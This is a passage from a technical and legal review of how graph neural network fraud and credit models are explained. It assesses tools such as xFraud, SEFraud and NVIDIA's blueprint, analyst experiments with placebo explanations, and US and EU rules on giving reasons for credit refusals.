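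The replay would also make it look as if the second sender did not contribute to the alert. If the two had paid in the opposite order, the replay would have attributed the alert to that sender instead, although their Shapley values are equal. A replay correctly shows when the alert arose, but it does not reliably show how much the alert now depends on each sender.

Each frame must also contain only what the bank knew at that moment. If an account's data includes the number of payments it received over the whole year, later activity will leak into the early frames. The same happens if an early frame shows a fraud label that the bank added to the sender months later.

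### Removing an account to see what happens

The tool by Singh and Mukherjea lets users add or remove nodes and edges, then immediately reruns the GNN and updates the explanation. Users can compare the prediction before and after adding a transfer, or remove an account to see how the model would have classified the others without it.

Singh and Mukherjea's main example comes from Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations. The GNN classified a theory paper as one on neural networks, and it made the same mistake for three of the paper's four neighbours. Removing the link to one of those three corrected the prediction. They conclude that the experiment confirms GNNExplainer's findings, but it is a weak test. GNNExplainer gave all four links nearly the same score, so they would have to remove each of the other three in turn to check the scores. Their GNN also scales messages by the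 number of links, so deleting one link changes the strength of the rest.

Users also need to be able to remove several accounts at once, because removing only one of account T's two flagged senders does not change the score.

The tool reruns the model on the whole graph after every edit, which could be slow on a bank's network. Singh and Mukherjea tested it only on citation data and say that formal user studies are still needed.

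*Regshock* (2021) describes a similar tool for studying systemic risk in financial networks. Its case study used a network with 125 nodes. Experts liked being able to intervene in the network, though one said the interactions were powerful but made the system a bit complex. That complexity would be a more serious drawback for an analyst with five minutes per alert.

### xFraud: do experts agree with the highlighted edges?

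Rao and colleagues compared edge scores with the judgment of human experts at eBay. They took 41 random "communities" from their test data, each consisting of a transaction and everything connected to it. The central transaction was fraudulent in 18 communities and legitimate in 23. Together, the communities contained 1,591 nodes and 3,344 edges, an average of about 82 edges per community.

Five experts rated each node's importance to the prediction about the central transaction as 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high). Their average pairwise agreement was 0.532, compared with about zero for random ratings. The experts did not rate edges, so Rao and colleagues scored each edge by averaging the ratings of its two nodes. An edge between two important nodes therefore counted as important even if the link itself was irrelevant to the prediction.

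The measure of agreement is the top-k hit rate:

hit rate = (edges in both the experts' top k and the explainer's top k) / k

If three of an explainer's five highest edges are also in the experts' top five, the hit rate is 0.6.

Rao and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with 13 centrality measures, which rank edges by their place in the network. One of these is edge betweenness, based on how many of the shortest paths between nodes run through an edge. Each method did better in some communities and worse in others, so they combined the two in a hybrid explainer:

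hybrid score = A × betweenness + B × GNNExplainer score

They chose A and B using the first 21 communities and tested the result on the other 20. One version used a grid search, which tries every value of A from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and sets B to 1 − A. The other used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients. These are the hit rates in the 20 test communities:

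| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.448 | 0.776 | 0.958 |
| Edge betweenness | 0.455 | 0.782 | 0.962 |
| Hybrid, grid search | 0.456 | 0.787 | 0.963 |
| Hybrid, ridge regression | 0.449 | 0.811 | 0.962 |

The evidence is weak for Rao and colleagues' claim that the hybrid consistently outperforms both of the measures it combines. Before rounding, its top-5 lead over betweenness is 0.0001, or about a hundredth of an edge across all 20 communities. For the top 20, the grid search set A to 1, which makes the hybrid identical to betweenness. The two methods' reported hit rates still differ by 0.0007 in the test communities and 0.01 in the training communities, presumably because of random tie-breaking. The top-5 lead is far smaller than those differences.

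The ridge version's lead of 0.029 in the top-10 result amounts to only 0.3 of an edge per community. It scored 0.608 on the training communities used to fit it, compared with 0.658 for betweenness. Its lead on the 20 new cases may therefore be due to chance. Its coefficient for betweenness was also negative, so it gave edges lower scores for higher betweenness, even though betweenness alone agreed with the experts.

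### What agreement with experts can establish

Edge betweenness, like personalized PageRank in the tests on artificial graphs, doesn't use the GNN, yet it matches the experts as well as GNNExplainer does. The experiment therefore measures whether explanations are plausible to experts, and a high hit rate doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

The model misclassified 14 of the 41 central transactions, with six false alarms and eight missed frauds. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show what caused the error, which may differ from what an expert considers important. An explainer that matched the experts perfectly in those cases could be hiding the error.

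In one false alarm, the detector gave a purchase a fraud probability of 0.972. The thickest edges in the diagram led to a shipping address with many fraudulent purchases, but staff investigated and found that the purchase was genuine. If the edge scores are faithful, a reviewer can see from the diagram that the prediction relied on the address's history, and can then check that history.

The hit rate is also too coarse to separate good explainers. On average, about 21 edges per community tied for the experts' highest score. When 21 edges tie, the software picks five of them at random as the experts' top five. An explainer that highlights five of the tied edges then matches only 1.2 of those picks on average, a hit rate of 0.24. Communities with fewer ties allow higher scores, but an explainer probably could not average close to 1. This may explain why GNNExplainer and all 13 centrality measures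 scored between 0.44 and 0.47 over the full set of communities.

Rao and colleagues report hit rates for their random baseline of 0.127 for the top 5 and 0.454 for the top 10. Under their definition, doubling k can at most double the expected hit rate of a random ranking, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. GNNExplainer's 0.445 for the top 5 probably beats chance, but by how much is uncertain.

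An investigator can still benefit from a picture that experts find sensible. Edge betweenness is simple to compute and doesn't need random starting weights. A bank that only wants a map of the neighbourhood could therefore use it instead of GNNExplainer, but shouldn't describe the map as the reason for the alert.

### Two experiments with professional fraud analysts

Even a diagram that experts find sensible may not help them decide cases. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help three professional analysts reviewing real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than a GNN. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation listing the six most influential input fields, with red for fields that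 raised the score and green for those that lowered it.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases. They made it more realistic by using the actual fraud rate of 15% instead of 50% and by letting analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague. They also added two placebos, one listing random fields and the other listing plainly irrelevant fields, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

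| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
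| With random fields | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant fields | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the analysts were most accurate without any help from the model. Their accuracy fell when they saw the model's score. Adding an explanation seemed to recover much of that loss, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

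In the 2022 study, the score improved accuracy and explanations did not improve it further. The fraud rate may explain part of the contrast. Analysts used to seeing few frauds will approve most purchases, which produces many errors if half the cases are fraudulent. Accuracy is a poor measure at the realistic rate too, because an analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions.

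Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. In their formula, a missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase, while blocking a legitimate customer costs 0.8 times that value. No explanation significantly changed the share lost.

Explanations made the analysts slower. The 2022 times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated case. Escalations fell from 5.9% with data only to 2.2% with the score, which accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds saved. TreeSHAP explanations then added 16 seconds, about six from extra escalations and the rest from the analysts' own reading time.

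The placebo results are the strongest evidence against the explanations. Random fields led to about the same accuracy and losses as genuine explanations, although the analysts rated the random information much lower. Genuine explanations did not make the analysts right more often, but the share of decisions they said they were sure of rose from 24% with the score alone to 27–36%.

This also weakens the evidence from studies that mainly collect opinions. In *FraudAuditor* (2023), experts spent 45 minutes with a visual tool for finding groups that defraud health insurers, then filled in a questionnaire. One said the tool could greatly shorten manual analysis, and another wanted to use it at work. Such comments can help a designer improve the tool, but they don't show that using it leads to better decisions.

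The 2022 experiment had only three analysts, and all of them saw the conditions in the same order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. With 500 purchases per condition, the experiment could reliably detect accuracy differences of about seven percentage points, so it can't rule out a small benefit, though that would have to outweigh the lost time.

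### Alert processing and over-reliance

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a larger experiment with less realistic cases. It recruited 159 people, most of them students. One of the three researchers worked at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, but the data concerned personal incomes and school grades instead of payments. Participants judged whether a model's positive predictions were right, a task similar to separating real alerts from false ones.

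In the first experiment, 102 students were right 59% of the time without SHAP explanations and 61% with them. A further statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five points. In the second, explanations again made no significant difference to accuracy, but they affected people's reasoning. For one case, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the explanation mentioned a student's absences, compared with two of the 20 who didn't see it. In written reflections from the first experiment, participants cited the model's confidence score as their main evidence after the data itself, which worries Weerts and colleagues because such scores are often inaccurate.

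An explanation could also persuade people to accept a wrong alert. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) measured this over-reliance in lending decisions. Participants followed 62.0% of incorrect recommendations without an explanation and 62.5% with a list of influential fields. The figure rose to 70.9% when the explanation predicted the loan's outcome, mostly because people more often followed wrong advice to refuse a loan.

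Lists of fields therefore neither caused nor prevented over-reliance in that experiment. A network diagram may have a different effect because a neat laundering loop, like a predicted outcome, suggests an account of what happened. It might therefore also make a wrong alert more convincing.

### Missing evidence on network diagrams

These experiments on decisions all tested lists of input fields rather than graph explanations. Such lists are still relevant to some banks. Interviews in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) describe a system that gives money-laundering investigators the most important features behind an alert. The banks considered these investigators the most important audience for explanations.

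The results may not carry over to diagrams. A list of fields mostly repeats data already on the analyst's screen, whereas a diagram can reveal an account three transfers away that would otherwise take several minutes to find. A diagram could therefore save time even if it were unfaithful to the model. But a crowded diagram could take longer to read than six lines of text. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* calls for research that measures how useful visualisations are to investigators.

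Some newer systems use language models to describe the graph in words. *FRACTION* (2026) generates written explanations of fraud detections and grades them for faithfulness, use of the graph, helpfulness, consistency and conciseness. Its developers checked the grading against human judgments of the texts, but that check does not show whether analysts make better decisions with the explanations. Gonzalez and Amo plan an experiment that varies a fraud detector's accuracy and whether participants see explanations, but they will measure trust, which can rise even if decisions don't improve.

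The cases that reach analysts are also likely to become harder. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a system that combines graph features, model explanations and AI agents, and decides whether to resolve a case automatically or send it to a person. The retailer's analysts already had a similar arrangement and mainly reviewed purchases for which the model's prediction was uncertain. Tests of diagrams should also use hard cases, because almost any explanation would look helpful on easy alerts.

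A bank could run the missing experiment on its own closed alerts. Each analyst would see some cases with no diagram, some with a GNNExplainer diagram, some with edges ranked by betweenness and some with edges highlighted at random. The order should vary between analysts, and the set should include known false alarms to measure over-reliance. If the GNNExplainer diagrams led to better decisions than no diagram, but not better than the betweenness diagrams, the benefit would come from seeing the network, not from knowing what the model used. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 82% to 87% would take about 820 decisions per condition.

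## Reports from banks and payment firms that use these explanations

Reports from working systems could show whether graph explanations are useful in practice. One of the most detailed comes from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the country's largest bank. *SEFraud* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a fraud detector developed by researchers at ICBC, the technology company Huawei and Peking University. The detector is a self-explaining network that scores both links and input fields.

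### How SEFraud scores links and data

SEFraud runs two rounds of message passing to produce an embedding for every node. Two small networks then turn the embeddings into masks. One combines a node's embedding with its original data and its type, and gives each input field a weight. The other gives each link a weight by combining the link's type with the embeddings of the two nodes it connects. The detector makes its prediction from the graph with these weights applied.

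All the parts train together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, training uses a triplet loss:

loss = max(0, d(y, p+) − d(y, p−) + α)

Here y is the true label, p+ is the prediction with the masks, and p− is the prediction with the masks' weights reversed. The distance d is the negative log of the predicted probability of the true label. The margin α is 0.1, and the triplet loss makes up 30% of the total loss.

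The triplet loss trains the detector to do worse when the masks are reversed, which makes it less likely to ignore them. But the required difference is small. If the detector gives a fraudster a probability of 0.90 with the masks, the loss is already zero when the reversed masks give 0.81. A bank with an alert threshold of 0.5 would flag the customer either way, so a low triplet loss doesn't mean the highlighted links were necessary for the alert.

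The loss also doesn't penalize keeping links, so many can have high weights at once. The networks that set the masks use embeddings of the whole neighbourhood, so SEFraud could in principle hide information in its masks, like the network that highlighted a violet node to signal "yes".

On artificial graphs with planted house, loop and grid patterns, the masks identified the planted edges with AUCs of 0.958 to 0.998 and scored higher than PGExplainer on three of four datasets. As in other tests with planted patterns, finding the planted edges doesn't show what the model used to make its predictions.

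### Four months of ICBC data

ICBC runs SEFraud in production, and Li and colleagues evaluated it on four months of the bank's real data. They trained the detector on one month and tested it on the next, which allows at most three tests. The average AUC for separating fraudulent from legitimate cases was 0.97, and recall was 0.98. Without the precision or the number of fraud cases, an outsider can't tell how many of the alerts were false.

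Each month's graph had about 86,000 nodes but only 18,000 links. Since a link joins two nodes, at least 50,000 of the nodes, or 58%, had no links at all. For those nodes, SEFraud worked like an ordinary classifier, and any explanation had to come from each node's own data.

Li and colleagues also tested SEFraud on an artificial dataset they generated from ICBC's statistics on customers and debts, with 100,000 nodes and about as many links. The detector's AUC was 99.7%. It fell to 97.0% without the mask for input fields, but only to 99.4% without the mask for links, which adjusts the weight of each link. A link at the top of an explanation may therefore have contributed little to the alert.

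### A guarantor and 100 flagged cases

In one example from the artificial data, SEFraud classified a customer called t2 as a fraudster. The highest-scoring link ran to t2's guarantor, S2, already known as a high-risk fraudster. The main input fields were a mortgage used as security, a fairly long contract and a subprime loan. Li and colleagues conclude that t2 may be unable to repay the debt.

The score shows only that the guarantor link had a high weight, so the story is plausible but unconfirmed. The model may have relied on signs of fraud in S2's data, on something else about S2, or on the fact that t2 had a guarantor at all. Replacing S2 with an honest guarantor and rerunning the model would help distinguish these possibilities. An investigator would still want to know about S2. Similarly, the weights for input fields don't show whether the long contract raised or lowered the fraud score.

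Li and colleagues then randomly picked 100 nodes that SEFraud had flagged, apparently also in the artificial data, and asked ICBC's experts to check them. The experts found the explanations logical and consistent with their business knowledge. The paper does not report how many of the 100 explanations, if any, the experts disagreed with.

The check also had no control explanations. An overdue balance or a subprime loan would look like a sensible reason for flagging almost any bad debtor, so the experts might have been just as satisfied with an explanation copied from another flagged customer. ICBC could have tested this with placebos, as the experiment with an online retailer's analysts did. It could have mixed in explanations from other flagged customers without telling the experts, then compared the approval rates.

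No one tested whether the highlighted links and fields drove the 100 predictions. A deletion test would rerun the model without them, which would take less than a tenth of a second for all 100 cases at SEFraud's reported speed of 0.4 milliseconds per node. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that bank experts found the explanations plausible, but not the claim that the explanations were faithful. The feedback from production is even weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues say only that it was very positive.

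### NVIDIA's blueprint scores fields, not links

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a fraud-detection "blueprint", an example system for banks to adapt. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Wants Banks to Hunt Fraud Rings, Not Just Bad Charges* (2026) illustrates the aim with a $47 gas station purchase that looks normal until the bank notices that the phone used to approve it also appears in 60 disputed charges that week.

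In the blueprint, a GNN turns each transaction and its surroundings into an embedding, and XGBoost calculates a fraud score from the embedding. NVIDIA's *Supercharging Fraud Detection in Financial Services with Graph Neural Networks (Updated)* (2024) says this design has "the explainability of decision trees". That is misleading, because the trees split on embedding values, which have no business meaning, and the sample settings build 1,536 trees. Shapley values for the trees' direct inputs might show that the eleventh number in the embedding raised the score by 0.2, which an investigator couldn't use.

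NVIDIA's software instead calculates Shapley values for the original data. The sample model in NVIDIA's *Passing Data to Triton Inference Server* has 13 numbers for each user, 24 for each merchant and 38 for each transaction. The software treats numbers that encode the same field as one player, so each field gets one score. Scoring the original data is better than scoring the embedding because an analyst can check a payment amount or a merchant's location.

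However, the model also receives a list of who bought from whom, and no output scores those connections. An explanation could show that the merchant's category raised the fraud score, but not that a link to a particular customer did. For the gas station purchase, it would omit the link, which is the main reason for using a graph. The sample graph contains only users and merchants, so a bank would also have to add phones before the model could detect that link.

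NVIDIA's *Financial Fraud Training*, a software package last updated in August 2026, describes an optional feature in which a language model turns the Shapley values into a short text for analysts. If that text mentioned a fraud ring, no link score would support the claim, but an analyst might still believe it because the detector uses a graph.

NVIDIA's *Financial Fraud Detection* calls the blueprint a reference example and runs it on synthetic data. It describes a supplier's offering and doesn't show what investigators at any bank receive.

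### Other banks and payment firms

*ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, designed at the Royal Bank of Canada, whose explanations cover both fields and neighbours. The system screens cheques that businesses deposit after hours. Clients can withdraw the money the next business day, but a domestic cheque can take five business days to clear, and reviewing one alert can take up to twenty minutes.

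ChequeMark adds up the weighted scores of three models: XGBoost, a GNN, and a model that looks for unusual clients. Shapley values explain the influence of input fields, while gradients and masking identify influential neighbours in the GNN. A language model then describes the results in plain words.

The weighting complicates the explanation. Suppose the GNN has a weight of 0.3, and removing one neighbour cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.4. The client's overall score then falls by only 0.15. A text that called this neighbour the main reason for the alert could therefore be wrong, even if the neighbour was the main reason for the GNN's score. The combined system would also give the bank three models to run and explain. On synthetic deposits with a simulated change in fraud patterns, it had an F1 score of 83.8, compared with 82.8 for XGBoost alone.

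*GraphRPM* (2024) describes a system that searches past financial transaction data for small graph patterns associated with fraud and uses the best ones as checks on new transactions. When a transaction fully matches a pattern, the match is the reason for the control, so no explainer has to estimate it. Analysts also use the patterns to study how past frauds worked. But fraudsters change their methods once the checks start to block them, so the firm has to search for new patterns regularly.

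Payment firms can also run graph models without publishing evidence about explanations. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (2026) reports a live comparison of a new credit-risk model with the models already in use at Weixin Pay, a Chinese payment service. The new model found more of the risky users and more of the money at risk, but these results don't show whether anyone could explain a particular user's score.

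Another way to avoid a separate explainer is to build the fraud score from parts that an auditor can inspect. *FraudGNAM* (Lee and Kim, 2026) adds up contributions from single input fields, pairs of fields, and filters that capture how data varies across the graph at different scales. The model performed better in 14 of 21 comparisons on benchmark data, so this design does not necessarily make detection worse. But a filter's contribution does not score individual links, so it could show that a customer's contrast with their neighbours raised the fraud score without identifying the neighbour responsible.

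### Explaining the alerts that a GNN closes

Some banks keep their rule-based monitoring and use a machine-learning model to sort the resulting alerts. Shahbazi and colleagues cite a GNN that cut false positives by more than 33.3% while keeping 98.8% of the true positives. If 950 of 1,000 alerts were false, such a system would leave investigators about 683 alerts, including 49 of the 50 true ones, so about 93% would still be false.

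Each remaining alert needs two explanations. The first is why the rule raised it, for example because a customer deposited more than a set amount of cash. The second, which the GNN's explanation should cover, is why the alert stayed open or moved up the queue. If a diagram combines the two, an investigator could mistake the rule's reason for the model's.

The roughly 317 closed alerts are harder to assess because investigators never see them. A validator has to check whether the model closed them for good reasons, but a highlighted subgraph can't show that a pattern is absent. A counterfactual that adds payments would be more useful because it could show how close the model came to keeping the alert. The bank could also test the decisions directly by sending a random sample of closed alerts to investigators.

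### Time per explanation

Li and colleagues argue that GNNExplainer is too slow for practical use, reporting about 7 seconds per explanation in a financial fraud detection system, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for SEFraud. Abolfadl (2026) also compares explainers in *KONTOGRAPH*, using a system for instant euro payments that he tested on simulated data. In that system, a small model learned to imitate a slow explainer that searches by changing the input.

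| Method | Time per explanation | Time for 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, reported by Li and colleagues | 7 s | 1.9 hours |
| SEFraud | 0.4 ms | 0.4 s |
| Search, reported by Abolfadl | 575.6 ms | 9.6 minutes |
| Model that imitates the search | 2.38 ms | 2.4 s |

European rules require instant payments to arrive within ten seconds, and Abolfadl allowed only 200 milliseconds for the whole decision. The search alone would take almost three times that. But a bank seldom needs the explanation before it decides whether to block a payment. It can calculate the explanation afterwards, while the alert waits for an investigator, and 1.9 hours of computing for a day's 1,000 alerts is manageable. Speed matters more if the bank wants to check that the explanations are stable, because running GNNExplainer ten times on each alert would take over 19 hours for the same 1,000 alerts.

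A fast model that imitates a search for explanations can also be hard to test. Across 57 explanations, the top five edges from Abolfadl's small model had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.904 with those from the search. But the typical case had only one candidate edge, so both methods had to select it. Abolfadl reports this as a null result and recommends publishing the number of candidate edges alongside any fidelity scores. The same caution applies to ICBC's sparse graph.

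### Records and model changes

Abolfadl's system logs every decision with the model version, the code version and the explanation shown at the time. Each entry depends on the one before it, so later changes to the log can be detected. This would help an auditor who finds that a new explanation diagram doesn't match the one on file.

Storing such records should cost little. The data and edge scores for a neighbourhood of 10,000 payments and 10,000 accounts take up roughly 1.2 megabytes, assuming about as many data fields as in the study by Shahbazi and colleagues. At 1,000 alerts a day, that comes to about 440 gigabytes a year before compression. Access to the records needs more care, because they contain other customers' data. Explanations released outside the bank can also help outsiders copy the model. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) showed this with graphs of molecules in *How Explanations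 Leak the Decision Logic*.

A bank has to run its explainer on the version of the model that raised the alert, because even converting a model to another file format can change which payments it flags. When Abolfadl converted a tree-based detector, the average score barely changed, but small rounding differences pushed some scores across the alert threshold. The number of alerts rose by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. An explanation calculated on the original file could therefore describe a payment that the original model would not have flagged.

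Automatic updates add to the problem. RAPIDS's *Orchestrating a Fraud Detection Model Lifecycle with cuDF, Prefect, MLflow, and Triton* (2026) shows how to automate NVIDIA's blueprint. By default, a new model replaces the old one if its F1 score is even slightly higher, and the software deletes the old version from the live system. A separate archive keeps the old model and its settings, so the bank can restore it to explain an old alert. But the test for replacement doesn't compare explanations, so switching models for a tiny gain in F1 could change the reasons investigators see from one day to the next.

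## Legal reasons owed to people refused credit

Applicants who are refused a loan usually see neither the model nor its edge scores. US law requires the lender to name the main factors that counted against the applicant, and EU law requires an explanation of how an automated system used the applicant's data. A GNN makes both duties harder to meet because the factor with the highest score may concern someone other than the applicant.

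### Specific and accurate reasons in the United States

The NCLC, a consumer law organisation, points out that the duty to give reasons dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers business and consumer credit. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the adverse action notice. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notice must either give the reasons or tell applicants they can request them.

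Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't simply say that the applicant, a joint applicant "or similar party" failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your guarantor's score was too low" would probably be inadequate.

Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A lender with a scoring system may list only factors that it scored, and must include every principal reason. These rules come close to legally requiring faithful explanations. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could break both, by naming a factor the model ignored and omitting the one it used.

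The lender doesn't have to say in the notice how or why a factor hurt the application, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It doesn't have to give edge scores either.

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the notice. One is to discourage discrimination, since a lender that has to state its reasons is less likely to refuse people for illegal ones. The other is to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances next time.

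### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published two circulars on complex models. In circular 2022-03, it confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still owe applicants specific reasons (Krieg DeVault, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*). In circular 2023-03, it said that a lender may not tick a reason on the regulation's sample form if that reason doesn't accurately describe the cause of the refusal (CFPB, 2023). The bureau also warned that overly broad or vague reasons don't comply with the law (reprinted by Compliance Alliance).

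The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models. The NCLC (2025) argues that consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

In April 2026, the bureau also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation of the Act. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating applicants worse because of a protected characteristic.

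### Which factors count as principal

A lender with a faithful explainer still has to decide which factors to name. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose them. Their method compares the refused applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile, divides the difference among groups of related fields, and selects the groups with the largest shares as the reasons to give.

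Shanklin and colleagues show how this can omit the factor most worth correcting. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in risk if the applicant fixes only this |
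|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry, even though correcting it would lower the risk score the most.

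Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone doesn't always work either, because it misses redundant problems, like the two flagged senders of account T. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method, so a lender should be able to explain why it chose its ranking method.

The reference profile affects the ranking too. One method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Shanklin and colleagues favour such a reference because it shows where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers instead used a strong profile in their example, set at the favourable 75th percentile of each field, although their method allows other choices.

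Computing an edge score by deleting a guarantor's edge compares the application with one that has no guarantor. For a notice explaining a refusal, it is more useful to compare the applicant's guarantor with the guarantor of someone who was barely approved.

### Two European judgments on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Article 22 allows them in limited cases, such as when a contract requires one or the person consents. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

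In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A company that sells GNN credit scores may therefore owe explanations to people who have never dealt with it.

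The CJEU decided how much a credit-scoring company has to explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

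The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The company has to make the explanation concise and easy to understand, even if its model is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

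A list of 500 edge scores would probably fail this standard for the same reason that a formula does. A diagram might help, since the GDPR's recitals encourage visualisation where appropriate, but it would have to reflect what the model did. The court's suggestion is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a highlighted subgraph.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court rather than simply withhold it. The authority or court then decides how much the applicant can see, so CK has no automatic right to the algorithm.

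### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk category also excludes credit scores for companies, but it includes those for sole traders because they are individuals.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the main duties for high-risk credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

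Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right can cover decisions that a person made using the system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The 2026 amendments didn't change Article 86, so its start date is still 2 August 2026. However, the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the provision classifying credit scoring as high-risk has been postponed to December 2027. A lender could argue that nobody can use the right before then. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service on that date until the design changes significantly, and a lender might claim that this exemption covers Article 86 too. The GDPR rights are therefore a safer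 basis for a request made today.

### A refusal that points to a guarantor

Suppose Maria, who owns a bakery, applies for a loan and offers her cousin Paul as guarantor. A GNN estimates her risk of default at 14%, and the lender rejects applicants above 10%. The explainer gives its highest importance score to the edge to Paul, who defaulted on his own loan three years ago.

As with the high-risk guarantor in ICBC's example, the edge score doesn't show which of Paul's data the model used, so it can't confirm the obvious reason to give Maria, "your guarantor's credit record". The table shows how two models could respond to changes in the application.

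| Change | Model A: risk | Model B: risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 14% | 14% |
| Delete the link to Paul | 12% | 12% |
| Replace Paul with the guarantor of someone barely approved | 8% | 8% |
| Clear Paul's default, keep his other data | 8% | 13% |
| Change only the district where Paul lives | 14% | 9% |

The link to Paul, the guarantor, has the same effect in both models, so a removal score can't distinguish them. The reason "Your guarantor's credit record" is accurate for model A but false for model B, where the main factor is Paul's address. The lender can find this out only by changing Paul's data one field at a time.

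The wording also has to be specific. "Information about people connected to you" would be true of both models, but Maria wouldn't know whether to check her guarantor, her customers or her landlord. She would know if the reason given were "your guarantor's credit record".

It also tells Maria something about Paul. In the US, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the record counted against her, so it can leave out the details. But she will probably guess that Paul had trouble repaying a debt. In the EU, the lender can't use Paul's privacy as a reason to tell her nothing. If it thinks an adequate explanation would reveal too much about him, it must take the disputed information to the authority or a court.

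Maria could contest some parts of the decision herself. She would know if Paul had withdrawn his guarantee, or if the lender had confused him with another man of the same name. She couldn't check whether his default was recorded correctly, but Paul could, using his own right of access.

An explanation based on the European court's suggestion could read, "With a guarantor who had no default on record, we would have approved your application." For model A, this is accurate if the new guarantor otherwise resembles Paul, and it gives Maria something to act on. Telling her to apply without a guarantor would be bad advice, because her risk would still be 12%.

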